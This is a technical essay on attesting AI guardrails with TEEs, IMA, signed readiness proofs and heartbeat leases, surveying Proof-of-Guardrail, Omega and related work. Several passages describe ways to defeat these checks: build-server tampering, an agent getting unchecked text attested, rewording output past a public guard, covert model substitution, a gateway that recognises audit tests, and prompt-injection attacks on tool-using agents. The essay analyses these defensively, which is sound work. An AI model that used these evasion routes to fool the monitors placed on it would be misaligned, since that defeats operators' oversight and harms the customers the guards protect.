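The image layer closes much of this gap by checking container hashes, signatures, the IMA log and a signed list of each program's components. It passes only if every declared item is present and unaltered and the machine loads no undeclared executable. According to the draft, however, IMA may miss scripts that a program loads or generates while it runs, which weakens this guarantee for the many AI systems that use Python.

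At this layer, the draft proposes using IMA to hash a guard's prompts, rules and policies, under control AI-L2.4, "Guardrail Configuration Integrity". The draft recommends keeping the guard's rules in separate files but doesn't require it, so a guard with its rules in source code can still comply through its container hash. Separate files make IMA's own rules more important, because if the shop moves its refund limit out of the container image and IMA doesn't measure the new file, the limit has less protection than before.

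AI-L2.2 covers the classifier's origin by requiring its publisher to sign a manifest of the weights, tokenizer and configuration. But a signature can't show that the classifier is any good. If the publisher trained it on data that an attacker had tampered with, the signature will still be valid.

AI-L2.1 uses authenticated encryption for the weights. The publisher encrypts them with a secret key, and the encryption also produces a short tag that depends on the key and every byte of the weights. The key service releases the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. That machine checks the tag as it decrypts the weights and rejects them if the tag is wrong. Nobody without the key can alter the weights and produce a matching tag.

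Spina and colleagues consider this equivalent to hashing. Decryption still has to process every byte, so it saves only a separate hashing pass at boot. At one gigabyte per second, that pass would take 100 seconds for 100 gigabytes of weights but only half a second for a 500-megabyte classifier, so the shop could simply hash its classifier.

The tag also doesn't show whether the weights are old or new. If the shop encrypts every release with the same key, an operator can put back last year's encrypted classifier, and it will decrypt without an error. The draft recommends recording a hash of the weights as evidence, which would let a verifier detect the swap.

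How much an outside party can see depends on who it is. In the draft's design, the component that compares evidence with reference values runs inside or next to the TEE and sends out only a signed verdict, which keeps details of the system private. The shop, as the application's operator, can see all the image evidence. Its customers can check that they are connected to a genuine TEE and may get a summary of the software's status, but they can't compare the policy file's hash themselves.

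The shop also has to decide whose signature to accept on the platform report. With some TEEs, it can verify the chip's signature directly using the manufacturer's public certificates. With others, the cloud provider verifies the hardware report and issues its own signed token. The second option is simpler, but the shop must trust the cloud provider, whose staff may be the operators it is worried about.

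### Who decides which measurement is right?

The shop has to supply the reference value for its own policy file, but it can't realistically produce one for each of the thousands of operating-system files in an IMA log. It could get those values from its Linux distributor. Potaroo's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a proposed standard format for reference values, and the proposal names manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible suppliers.

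The verifier could avoid a long list by accepting any file with a valid signature. But the IMA documentation warns that a valid signature doesn't show that the verifier approves of the file. The shop may have signed dozens of gateway releases, but it wants to run only one.

The shop can prevent rollback by removing the old release's hash from its list of approved hashes. If some machines still run the old release during an update, both hashes must be on the list, so an operator can keep using the old release until the security team removes its hash. For firmware, Spina and colleagues instead require a minimum version number.

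Someone also has to confirm that the approved hash corresponds to the code that reviewers read. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings gets identical files, so an independent team can rebuild the gateway and check its hash. Many ordinary builds aren't reproducible, often because they store the build time in the program. The policy file doesn't need a reproducible build because reviewers can read the file itself. The classifier is the hardest part to check this way. Training on graphics processors often produces slightly different weights each time, so a second team may not get the same hash even if nobody has tampered with anything.

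A transparency log can help expose secret releases. It is a public log that people can add entries to, but nobody can remove entries undetected. If the verifier accepts only releases that appear in the log, an attacker who steals the shop's signing key must publish an entry for the malicious release, where the security team can find it. This protects the shop only if somebody reads the log, and the first refunds may go out before they do. Spina and colleagues use such a log for attestation results, so a component that reports a false verdict leaves a public contradiction.

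Under the composite baseline rule, a platform vendor's reference values for the kernel, operating system and monitoring software override those of its customer (the "tenant"). To enforce this rule, the system must distinguish the two sets of values, for example by requiring a different signing key for each. The verifier then rejects a kernel hash signed with the tenant's key.

The shop could use the same arrangement for its policy. A company-wide security team could sign a maximum refund of $200, and the shop's managers could sign a lower one. Spina and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for the data sources that an AI system may search, in which a tenant can add sources only within the platform's limits. A hash comparison can't enforce a maximum by itself, so the gateway or the verifier would have to read both files and compare the amounts.

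The verifier needs protection too. If an operator adds the weakened policy's hash to the verifier's list, the verifier will sign an approval that looks correct. Spina and colleagues recommend measuring the verifier's own settings, including its reference values. Someone outside the verifier must then know the correct hash of those settings.

### A valid attestation of a bad guard

Suppose an attacker breaks into the shop's build server. The reviewers have approved the gateway's source code, but while the server compiles it, the attacker's software inserts an exception that allows refunds of any size to one account. The server hashes the altered program, adds the hash to the manifest and signs the manifest with the real key. The verifier then receives that hash as its new reference value.

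When the gateway's machine starts, IMA measures the altered program correctly and the TPM signs a genuine quote. The nonce is fresh, the log matches the registers, and the program's hash matches its reference value, so the key service releases the payment key to the altered gateway, which will let the attacker empty the shop's account.

A build attack of this kind on SolarWinds, an American software company, came to light in 2020. Malware on the company's build system replaced a source file during compilation, and SolarWinds signed the resulting updates and sent them to customers.

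The draft mainly defends against supply-chain attacks by combining IMA with signatures from a trusted build service. This would catch an attacker who replaced the gateway after the build, but not one who controls the build service, because the signature would be genuine. An independent rebuild would catch that attacker, since a clean server building the same source code would produce a different hash. For this to work at startup, the verifier must refuse a reference value until both the build service and the independent server have signed it.

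Rebuilding can also fail to expose a malicious guard. If both servers use the same compromised compiler, they can produce the same malicious program. And if the attacker hides the exception in the source code and the reviewers miss it, every honest rebuild will reproduce the malicious guard and confirm its hash.

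## What have attested AI guards achieved in tests?

Suppose the shop promises its customers that a classifier screens every reply for other people's personal data. Customers can't see the shop's server, so the shop could secretly skip the classifier to save money. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets customers check such a promise. Researchers at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California built it on the assumption that the developer who runs the agent might be dishonest.

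### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

The developer puts the guard inside a wrapper, an open-source program that carries every message to and from the agent. The wrapper runs in a TEE, which measures it at launch. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, including its secret prompts, only after this measurement. The measurement therefore identifies the guard and reveals nothing about the agent.

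When a customer sends an input x, the agent drafts a response, the guard checks it, and the wrapper returns a final response r. The wrapper also computes Hash(x, r) and asks the TEE for an attestation containing that hash and the wrapper's own measurement. The customer then makes three checks:

1. The signature must lead back to the TEE's vendor.
2. The measurement must match the one that the customer computes from the published wrapper.
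3. The hash must match the input that the customer sent and the response that came back.

The hash is worth trusting because the measurement identifies the wrapper, and the wrapper's source code, which anyone can read, shows that it attests a response only after the guard has run. If the customer's input contains something unpredictable, the input also works as a nonce.

This evidence arrives with each response, which is too late to stop an action. By the time a customer reads an attested reply saying a refund is on its way, the payment system may already have sent the money. The shop could still check the wrapper at startup by having the key service release the payment key only to a TEE that reports the wrapper's measurement.

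### Results on Amazon's servers

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools. They ran the tests in Nitro Enclaves, the TEEs of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and tried two guards. Llama Guard 3 is a classifier that looks for unsafe content, and Loki is a program that picks out factual claims in a response and checks them with web searches. The agent's only configured route to a language model was a local proxy in the wrapper, where the guard could inspect inputs, tool calls and outputs.

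The tests simulated three attacks. Changing a line of the guard's code made the measurement fail to match in 10 of 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the attestation made the signature check fail in 100 of 100 trials. Changing the response made the hash fail to match in 100 of 100 trials.

These are weak tests of security. Hash functions and signatures are designed to detect such changes, so any correct implementation should score 100%, and more trials would tell us little. The tests could have exposed a bug, such as a verifier that didn't compare the hashes, and the researchers present them as a check on their implementation. But none of the simulated attackers replayed an old attestation, tried to get text past the guard from inside the TEE, or attacked the hardware.

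The speed measurements say more about whether a shop could use the system:

| Step | Without a TEE | With Proof-of-Guardrail | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 checks a message | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| The agent writes a response (same test) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki checks facts | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| The agent writes a response (same test) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

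Jin and colleagues give an average increase of 34%, which matches the two Llama Guard rows, but the average of all four rows is 30%. Individual times also varied widely, so these percentages are rough. Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds and verifying it took about 5, a delay that a customer waiting for a chat reply would hardly notice.

The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of the small baseline server. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold the guard's whole software environment in memory. An organization whose gateway already needs a machine that large would see a much smaller increase.

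### What the proof leaves out

In these tests, the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an outside service, rather than running the classifier inside the TEE. The attestation therefore covered the code that called the classifier but not the classifier's weights. As with any rented classifier, the service could switch models unnoticed. The wrapper can require a particular security certificate when it connects, but the certificate only identifies the company that answered. Jin and colleagues let each verifier decide whether to trust such services.

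The right classifier also makes many mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe cases (a recall of 0.54), and 41% of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.59). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. At that recall, it would miss about 460 of every 1,000 unsafe messages, and the responses to them could all carry valid proofs.

Customers can check the measurement only if the guard is public, so a dishonest developer doesn't have to wait for random mistakes and can run a private copy, rewording a harmful response until the guard accepts it. The paper's example is a financial news agent that misleads its users while showing them a genuine proof.

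The agent could also attack the wrapper from inside. The wrapper loads the agent after the measurement, so the measurement can't reveal an agent designed for sabotage. The researchers' enclave contains a server that attests data sent to it. If an agent could run its own commands in the enclave, it might get that server to attest text the guard had never checked. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper should accept only prompts and other material that can't execute, and that its developers must fix any flaw that would let the agent bypass the guard. That restriction is awkward for an agent used mainly to run tools, because the tools would need to run somewhere that can't reach the wrapper.

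The public demonstration on Telegram, a messaging service, is weaker than the full design because the agent decides whether to call the attestation server, and the hash covers the agent's response but not the user's question. In the published example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the answer begins with "No". A dishonest developer could show the same answer and valid attestation with a different question.

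Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. At best, the proof shows that an approved guard ran on one response. It doesn't show that the guard's verdict was right or that its policy was good enough. It also doesn't rule out a second copy of the agent running elsewhere with the same passwords and no guard. The researchers propose that users demand proofs of guards that experts have tested and recommend. I think this is sensible, but it means users' safety depends on the quality of those recommendations, which attestation can't establish.

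### Three related designs

Three other projects attest different things. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run safety tests inside a TEE so that outsiders can check which model got which score. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) present Omega, a platform that holds many agents in one confidential virtual machine and checks their tool calls against rules. In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) proposes a guard that acts as the model chooses each word.

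| | Proof-of-Guardrail | Attestable Audits | Omega | Ethical Hyper-Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation covers | The wrapper and guard, each response and (in the full design) its input | Model weights, test code, test data and score | The platform, GPU, agent, models, policies, input and result | The enforcement program and a hash of the policy |
| Users must trust | AWS and any outside model services | AWS | AMD, NVIDIA, Omega's own runtime and its registry of components | The TEE's maker, the people who sign policies, and the policy's translation into a grammar |
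| Stage reached | Prototype with tests | Prototype with tests | Prototype, tested without two of its main protections | Proposal, with a small formal model but no performance tests |
| Measured cost | 25–38% more time per step | About 48 times the price of GPU processing | About 25 seconds to attest everything at startup, then 0.2 seconds per request | None reported |

### Tying a test score to a classifier

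*Attestable Audits* addresses part of what Proof-of-Guardrail leaves unsolved. Developers often publish a model card, a document describing a model and its test results. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card does not cryptographically guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the model's owner and an auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, so neither has to show its files to the other. The TEE hashes the model, the test code and the test data, runs the tests, and publishes a signed statement that links those hashes to the score. When a second TEE later starts up and loads the model to serve users, it compares the model's hash with the one in the statement and stops if they differ.

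The researchers tested general-purpose language models, but the shop could apply the method to its classifier. An auditor might collect 500 emails, mark the ones that leak personal data, and have a TEE sign the classifier's error rate on them. The key service could then refuse the payment key to any gateway whose classifier had no signed error rate or a high one. The shop would have evidence of the classifier's accuracy as well as its identity, though the error rate would apply only to emails similar to the auditor's 500.

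Their prototype was slow because Nitro Enclaves made it run the model on ordinary processors. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second in the enclave, compared with 202 on a GPU. At the researchers' prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much in the enclave. They report a multiple of 21.7, but that matches their prices for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect a GPU with its own TEE to reduce the multiple to about 5, but they didn't test one. An auditor would pay this cost only once per release, not for every reply.

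To fit the model into the enclave, they also stored its weights at lower precision. On a multiple-choice test, this version got 51.4% right, while the higher-precision version on the GPU got 58.9%. A compressed classifier's test score may therefore not apply to the full classifier, even if a TEE attests that the compressed one was made from the full one.

### Omega's rules and missing protections

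Omega runs the agent's model inside the attested platform, so its evidence can cover the model's weights, which Proof-of-Guardrail's tests left out. It stores the slow measurements to avoid repeating them. Bodea and colleagues timed attestation at 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. After that, each request needs new hashes only for items such as the user's input, the user's policy and the result. Attesting the input and result took about 0.2 seconds.

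Omega's guard is a rule engine that runs outside the agent. Its rules can restrict which tools an agent calls, with which arguments and how many times. A limit on calls would have stopped the shop's agent from issuing fifty $199 refunds.

The researchers tested the rules against five kinds of attack, in which hostile text told the agent to do things such as leak private files or buy an item twice. Between 90% and 100% of the attacks worked without the rules, and none worked with them. For one kind of attack, however, the rule only asks the user to confirm the action, so the result depends on the user spotting the problem. The rule engine took about 40 milliseconds per check, compared with the 1.67 seconds the model needed for a request.

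I would read the 0% figure narrowly, because the researchers designed the attacks, built imitation tools for them, and wrote a policy to match each attack. The result is good evidence that the engine enforces the rules it has, but much weaker evidence that an administrator who had never seen an attack would have written the right rule. Blocking attacks also only partly restored the models' accuracy on the user's task. The best of three models made the correct tool call 99% of the time without hostile text, 71% with it, and 81% with both hostile text and rules.

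More seriously, the prototype ran without the hardware privilege levels that are supposed to keep an agent away from the rule engine's memory, and without the trusted boot that measures Omega's own software. The experiments therefore couldn't test whether a hostile agent could break through the privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues estimate that adding those levels would increase the running time by at most 0.03%.

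They also analyzed the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in cryptographic protocols. Under their assumptions, which include that the hardware's attestation works, a user who successfully verifies a report can be sure that a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof covers a mathematical model of the protocol, not the prototype's code.

### Running the classifier on a GPU

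*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) lists Llama Guard and several other well-known guard models, all built on the assumption that accurate classification needs a GPU. If it does, a TEE that covers only the main processor would not protect the classifier. Newer NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU.

Omega uses this mode on NVIDIA's H100. The software in the virtual machine first asks the GPU for a signed report of its identity, firmware version and confidential features. If the report is good, the software and the GPU set up an encrypted channel, and the GPU rejects commands sent outside it. The virtual machine then puts a hash of the GPU's report into its own attestation, so a remote user can check both together.

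Like other platform evidence, the GPU's report doesn't identify the model running on the chip. In Omega, software in the virtual machine hashes the model separately.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with confidential mode on and off. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, found that turning it on reduced text-generation throughput by about 1–3% on well-configured systems and by 30–40% with standard software.

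Much of that difference came from how the software sends work to the GPU. In confidential mode, each command took about 12 microseconds longer because it went through an encrypted channel. In a simulated step of text generation, software that sent about 181 separate commands took 2.41 times as long with confidential mode on. When the software bundled the whole step into one command, the step took 1.04 times as long.

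These figures may not apply to a guard. Asad and Grunseid found high overhead for work with long inputs and short outputs, which describes a classifier that reads an email and returns a single score. But they attribute much of the overhead of reading long inputs to encrypted traffic between GPUs, which a guard that fits on one GPU would avoid. They didn't measure attestation or startup time, so the shop would also have to measure how long its gateway takes to become ready.

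*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable loss of throughput in confidential mode on the older H100. The larger of the two models tested also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than it did with the mode off. An operator who sized a guard from benchmarks run without confidential mode could therefore run out of capacity under heavy load.

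*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, notes that the evidence from H100s is mostly about keeping data secret, and much less about whether tool calls are intact or messages are fresh, which matter more for a guard. None of these GPU studies tested a guard's classifier. Omega comes closest, but its GPU runs the agent's model, and its guard is a set of rules.

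### Blocking words before the model writes them

Ethical Hyper-Velocity would enforce policy earlier than the other designs. A language model scores every possible next token at each step. Sharma proposes to translate the policy into a grammar of permitted actions and set the score of any token that would break the grammar to minus infinity, so the model can't choose it. In the paper's medical example, regulators halve the maximum dose of a cancer drug to 0.75 mg/m², after which the model can't write a higher dose. At the shop, an agent under the same scheme would be unable to finish writing a refund call for $2,000.

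The TEE would check its policy's hash by remote attestation at a fixed interval, 60 seconds in the medical example. If it couldn't renew the attestation when the interval ended, it would block all actions.

The reported results come from a model checker, a program that explores every state of a simplified design. It found 324 distinct states, with three possible actions, and the design permitted no forbidden action in any of them. Model checking helps find errors in the logic, but it doesn't test an implementation. Sharma mentions a proof of concept but gives no speed measurements for it, and lists less than one millisecond per check as a target.

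The paper is also inconsistent about where the central step, removing forbidden tokens, happens. In its architecture, the TEE on the main processor removes them, and the GPU is untrusted. But its discussion of hardware attacks places this step on the GPU. In that case, an operator who controlled the GPU might skip the step while the TEE's attestation remained valid.

Even a correct implementation would control only the form of an action. Fifty refunds of $199 could all fit the grammar, and Sharma acknowledges that a harmful action in a permitted form would go ahead and be recorded as compliant.

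*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) addresses this problem for agents on shared supercomputers. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the authorized job and looks for patterns across several agents. Such a system could use a record of fifty refunds to one account as evidence, but that record wouldn't exist until the agent had started work.

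## How can a guard prove that it is available?

A machine can pass every attestation check and have no working guard a minute later. Attestation identifies the files that the shop's gateway loaded, but the gateway can still run out of memory and crash. If the shop relies on the gateway to report errors, its dashboard will stay green after a crash, because a crashed gateway can't report anything. The shop therefore needs the gateway to prove regularly that it works, and the key service to treat silence as a failure.

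### Five levels of evidence

The shop could collect several kinds of evidence that the gateway works. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | How the shop gets it | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The process exists | Ask the operating system which programs are running | The gateway has frozen or is still loading its classifier |
| The port answers | Connect to the gateway or request its status page | The gateway answers but has no rules or no classifier |
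| The policy is loaded | Ask the gateway for a hash of the policy in its memory | A bug in the code that applies the policy, or a broken classifier |
| The verdicts are correct | Submit known-answer tests | A fault that affects only other inputs, or an impostor that replies in the gateway's place |
| A fresh, signed reply contains those verdicts | Send a nonce with the tests and check the signature | A fault that the tests don't touch, or one that begins after the gateway signs |

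Most operators already collect the weaker kinds of evidence. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, sends each container regular probes. *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* gives the example of a deadlock, where an application is running but can't make progress. Because the process still exists, only a probe that requires a response would reveal the problem. When such a probe fails, Kubernetes restarts the container.

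Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes several ways to probe a container, such as running a command inside it and treating an exit code of 0 as success, or requesting a web page and checking the status code. The result depends on how the developer wrote that command or page. If the gateway's status page always returns "OK", the probe will succeed even while the classifier is still loading.

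A policy hash would catch the deployment of Microsoft's toolkit in which a developer forgot to load any policy files. The gateway that compares refund amounts as text would pass the hash check because it has the right policy, so only a test of its verdicts can reveal that it applies the policy wrongly.

A signature without verdicts is also weak evidence, because it shows only that some process with the key is running. None of this evidence shows that every tool call passes through the gateway. The tests go to the gateway, so they can't reveal a gift-card tool that a developer connected directly to the agent.

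### A signed readiness proof

The shop can combine all five levels in one exchange. It first has to give the gateway a signing key that nobody else can use. As the gateway starts in its TEE, it generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in its attestation report. Spina and colleagues call a key like this "attestation-bound". Once the verifier approves the report, the key service knows which public key belongs to the approved gateway, and it assigns the gateway a new session number. The exchange then has four steps:

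1. The key service sends a nonce and two test calls. One is a $1,000 refund without human approval, which the gateway must block. The other is a $45 refund, which it must allow.
2. The gateway runs both calls through the code that judges real calls.
3. The gateway signs a message containing the nonce, a hash of the test calls, its two verdicts, the hash of its current policy, the session number and an expiry of 60 seconds.
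4. The key service checks the signature and every field. If they are all correct, it gives the gateway permission to work for 60 seconds.

The key service needs both tests because a gateway that blocks everything would pass the first, and one that allows everything would pass the second. With these amounts, a gateway that compares numbers as text would fail both tests, because "1000" comes before "200" in text order and "45" comes after it. It would pass both if the shop had chosen $300 and $150.

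The $45 test must not pay anyone. This is easy to ensure at startup, because the gateway doesn't have the payment key yet. Later tests would need a dummy account that the payment system never pays. The refund tests check only the rules, so the classifier needs its own pair of tests, such as a reply containing a made-up customer's address and a harmless reply about opening hours.

The expiry raises the question of whose clock to use. Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no clock they can trust, because the only clock is outside the TEE, where an operator could change it. They describe a way round this in which the signed message gives a length of time and the relying party measures it on its own clock:

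time of the action − time the nonce was sent < permitted lifetime

Suppose the key service sends its nonce at 9:00:00 and the reply arrives at 9:00:20. The permission ends at 9:01:00, not 9:01:20, because the gateway may have signed the reply at 9:00:01 and crashed while the network delayed the message.

The gateway should also hash the policy in its memory after it receives the nonce, instead of signing a hash that it saved at boot. Even then, as Birkholz and colleagues note, the machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence, so this kind of proof can only shorten the time between measuring the policy and relying on the result.

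### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the gateway runs 20 copies of its classifier and assigns each reply to one of them at random. One copy is damaged and lets everything through. A single test reply that the gateway should block has a 95% chance of reaching a good copy, so the gateway will probably pass the test.

More generally, if a guard gives the wrong verdict on a fraction p of independent cases, the probability that it passes n tests is:

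(1 − p)^n

When p is 5%, the gateway passes 58 tests in a row 5.1% of the time and 59 in a row 4.8% of the time, so the shop needs 59 tests to have a 95% chance of catching the damaged copy. Rarer faults require many more tests. The last column of the table assumes that the tests run one after another and that each takes 0.55 seconds, the time Jin and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3 in their proof-of-guardrail system.

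| Share of cases the guard gets wrong | Tests for a 95% chance of catching it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3 seconds |
| 10% | 29 | 16 seconds |
| 5% | 59 | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 299 | 2 minutes 44 seconds |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 27 minutes |

The shop could run a few hundred tests at startup and only a few each time the gateway renews its permission. If renewals come once a minute and each includes two new replies that the classifier must block, the shop will have run 60 such tests after half an hour. Reusing the same two replies would help much less, because it might eventually expose the damaged copy but would never expose a fault that affects only other kinds of reply.

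The formula assumes that each test has the same independent chance of exposing the fault, which isn't true of most software bugs. If the gateway mishandles only refunds in foreign currencies, a thousand tests in dollars will all pass. The shop should therefore base some tests on past customer emails, so that they resemble real work, and write others for known weak points, such as amounts just above and below the limit.

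An ordinary classifier would also fail a large random test, even when it is working normally. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe cases in Jin and colleagues' experiment, so it would almost certainly get some of 59 unsafe examples wrong. For a startup check, the shop should choose examples that the approved classifier got right before its release. A wrong verdict on one of them would suggest that something has changed.

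### Detecting a partly replaced model

If the shop rents its classifier, the provider could send some requests to a cheaper model. This is harder to detect than a damaged copy because the cheaper model is usually right. Suppose it handles 10% of requests and gets 5% of the shop's examples wrong. Only 0.5% of tests would fail, and the shop would need to run 598 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

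*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how well an outsider can detect this kind of substitution in models that write text. The auditor sends prompts to the provider and uses a private copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each response is. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all their responses a little more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the responses that still look unusual.

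The researchers mixed real responses from substitute models into responses from the advertised one. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. The substitute in that setting was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform.

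The method also raised false alarms in up to 6.9% of audits of an honest provider. That rate may be acceptable for an occasional audit, but a startup check with the same rate could block about one in 14 starts even when the provider is honest. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, which a shop that rents a closed classifier won't have.

### When a guard can recognise the test

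All these calculations assume that the guard treats tests like any other input. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could violate this assumption by comparing each prompt with known test questions, then sending matches to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. The provider could also use the genuine model more often when the pattern of requests looks like an audit.

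A tampered gateway could do the same with much less effort, because any call that arrives with a nonce and a request for a signature must be a test from the readiness proof. The gateway could judge those calls correctly and let all others through.

The shop can make some tests harder to spot by sending them through the agent's usual route, without a nonce, and varying the names and amounts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a similar approach for rented models, sending natural-looking questions, each only once, so that the provider can't easily identify the audit. A hidden test can still miss substitutions. When *API-TAIL* adapted this method to allow for honest differences between providers, it detected none of the 10% substitutions with 200 requests. The comparison comes from a competing method's developers, who had to choose how to adapt this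 one.

Some changes to a model may be impossible to detect from its output. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish a model's responses from those of a compressed version of the same model, but the classifiers' accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers suggest trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a possible solution.

Attestation and known-answer tests therefore work best together. Attestation can detect a gateway that somebody has altered to recognise tests, unless somebody has approved the altered version. Tests can detect an approved gateway that has broken down, because it should behave the same during a test as in normal use. If the shop rents a classifier without attestation, it has only the tests.

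### Leases and heartbeats

A readiness proof shows only that the guard was ready at one moment, so the gateway has to keep renewing it. A lease is a permission that expires unless the guard renews it with regular messages, called heartbeats. A dead man's switch withdraws trust when those messages stop.

One successful check doesn't prove that a guard is still available, as Microsoft's toolkit shows. In Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification for how AI agents verify each other, one agent sends a challenge that expires after 30 seconds, and the other signs it. The first agent then stores the result for 900 seconds by default and reuses it unless the caller asks for a fresh check, so an agent that crashed just after the check could look verified for another 15 minutes. Microsoft's *ADR 0009* (2025), a record of a design decision, had already listed freshness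 among the gaps between the toolkit and RFC 9334.

Microsoft's *ADR 0005* (2026) calls these crashed but still trusted agents "ghost agents" and proposes heartbeats to deal with them. The toolkit gives each agent a trust score of up to 1,000, and an agent with a high score might stay above the threshold if missed heartbeats lowered its score only slightly. Microsoft therefore proposes a hard gate that lets an agent act only if its identity and authority are valid and its heartbeat is current. Even an agent with a score of 900 loses its authority if its heartbeats stop.

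By default, the agent sends a heartbeat every 150 seconds, and each one is valid for 300 seconds. If no new heartbeat arrives in that time, the toolkit suspends the agent's authority. After 600 seconds, it marks the agent as expired. A suspended agent recovers as soon as it sends another heartbeat, but an expired agent must first show that its delegated authority is still valid.

Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* still lists the proposal, dated April 12, 2026, as under review. It also lists an accepted decision to fail closed when the toolkit can't evaluate a policy, but that rule applies only when an error occurs, and a crashed agent may not produce an error.

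Spina and colleagues recommend shorter times. By default, their framework collects evidence about a running machine every 60 seconds, and a component called the publisher sends the results to relying parties. If the machine stops reporting for 120 seconds, twice that interval, the publisher notifies them of a failure and they stop trusting the machine.

The table follows a gateway that sends a heartbeat and crashes one second later.

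| Seconds after the last heartbeat | ADR 0005 | Framework of Spina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The heartbeat arrives | The report arrives |
| 1 | The gateway crashes | The gateway crashes |
| 60 | Authority continues | A report is missing, but trust continues |
| 120 | Authority continues | The publisher announces a failure, and trust ends |
| 150 | A heartbeat is missing, but authority continues | No trust |
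| 300 | Authority ends (suspended) | No trust |
| 600 | The agent expires | No trust |

Under ADR 0005, permission lasts for 299 seconds after the gateway crashes. Under the framework of Spina and colleagues, it lasts for 119 seconds plus the time the failure message takes to arrive. If the gateway crashed just before its next heartbeat was due, these times would be about 150 and 60 seconds.

These minutes matter if the agent can act without the gateway. Suppose the shop's mail server accepts replies as long as the lease is valid, and the agent sends ten replies a minute. About 50 replies could go out unchecked under ADR 0005's timing, compared with about 20 under the shorter timing.

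A shorter lease also makes false alarms more likely. In both designs, the permission lasts exactly two intervals, so a single lost message leaves no margin. If the heartbeat due at 150 seconds is lost, the next is due at 300 seconds, just as the lease ends, and a slight delay will suspend a healthy gateway. At 576 heartbeats a day, a 1% loss rate would cause about six short suspensions daily. If the gateway sent a heartbeat every 100 seconds instead, two in a row would have to be lost to cause a suspension, which would happen about once every 12 days if losses were independent.

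In ADR 0005, the heartbeat is a background message with the agent's identity, the time and a hash of its delegated authority. A separate background task could keep sending heartbeats even if the part of the gateway that judges calls froze. The shop can detect such a freeze by requiring new test verdicts for each renewal, as in the readiness proof.

ADR 0005 also lets operators turn on a "legacy mode", in which agents that send no heartbeats keep their authority. Microsoft intends this for people upgrading older systems. For a guard, it would restore the original problem, because a missing heartbeat would be treated as permission.

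Before an unusually risky action, such as a $5,000 refund that a manager has approved, the key service can request an immediate check instead of relying on the current lease. Spina and colleagues recommend that relying parties be able to do this between regular checks. They also require a failure to cancel every unexpired approval immediately. The cancellation works only if the failure message arrives, whereas a lease expires without any message.

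Birkholz and colleagues describe a version of the dead man's switch inside the machine. A protected timer, for example in a TPM, forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. This could restart a frozen gateway, but the gateway would still have to prove that it was the approved one.

### Restarts and replayed messages

An operator could stop the gateway, replace its policy file and restart it within 20 seconds. Under ADR 0005, the next heartbeat could still arrive on time, and it would contain no sign that the policy had changed. If the restart took six minutes, the gateway would be suspended, but its first heartbeat after restarting would restore its authority.

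Spina and colleagues have a better rule for guards, which treats every reboot or crash recovery as a new session. The relying party must discard its trust in the old session and require complete attestation again. At the shop, the key service should apply this rule even when only the gateway's process restarts, because the gateway reads its policy file then. The restarted gateway would generate a new signing key, so it couldn't renew the old lease.

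Old messages can cause a similar problem. Spina and colleagues number each machine's messages and have relying parties reject any number that isn't higher than the last one they accepted. But the count starts again after a reboot. Suppose the gateway had reached message 5,000 before it restarted and has since sent 12. An attacker who recorded message 4,000 could replay it, and the number alone wouldn't show that the message was old, because 4,000 is higher than 12.

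The framework's signature covers a timestamp as well as the number, so a relying party that checks the time should reject the old message. But the signature doesn't cover a session number. Adding one, as in the shop's readiness proof, would let the key service reject the message without depending on anyone's clock.

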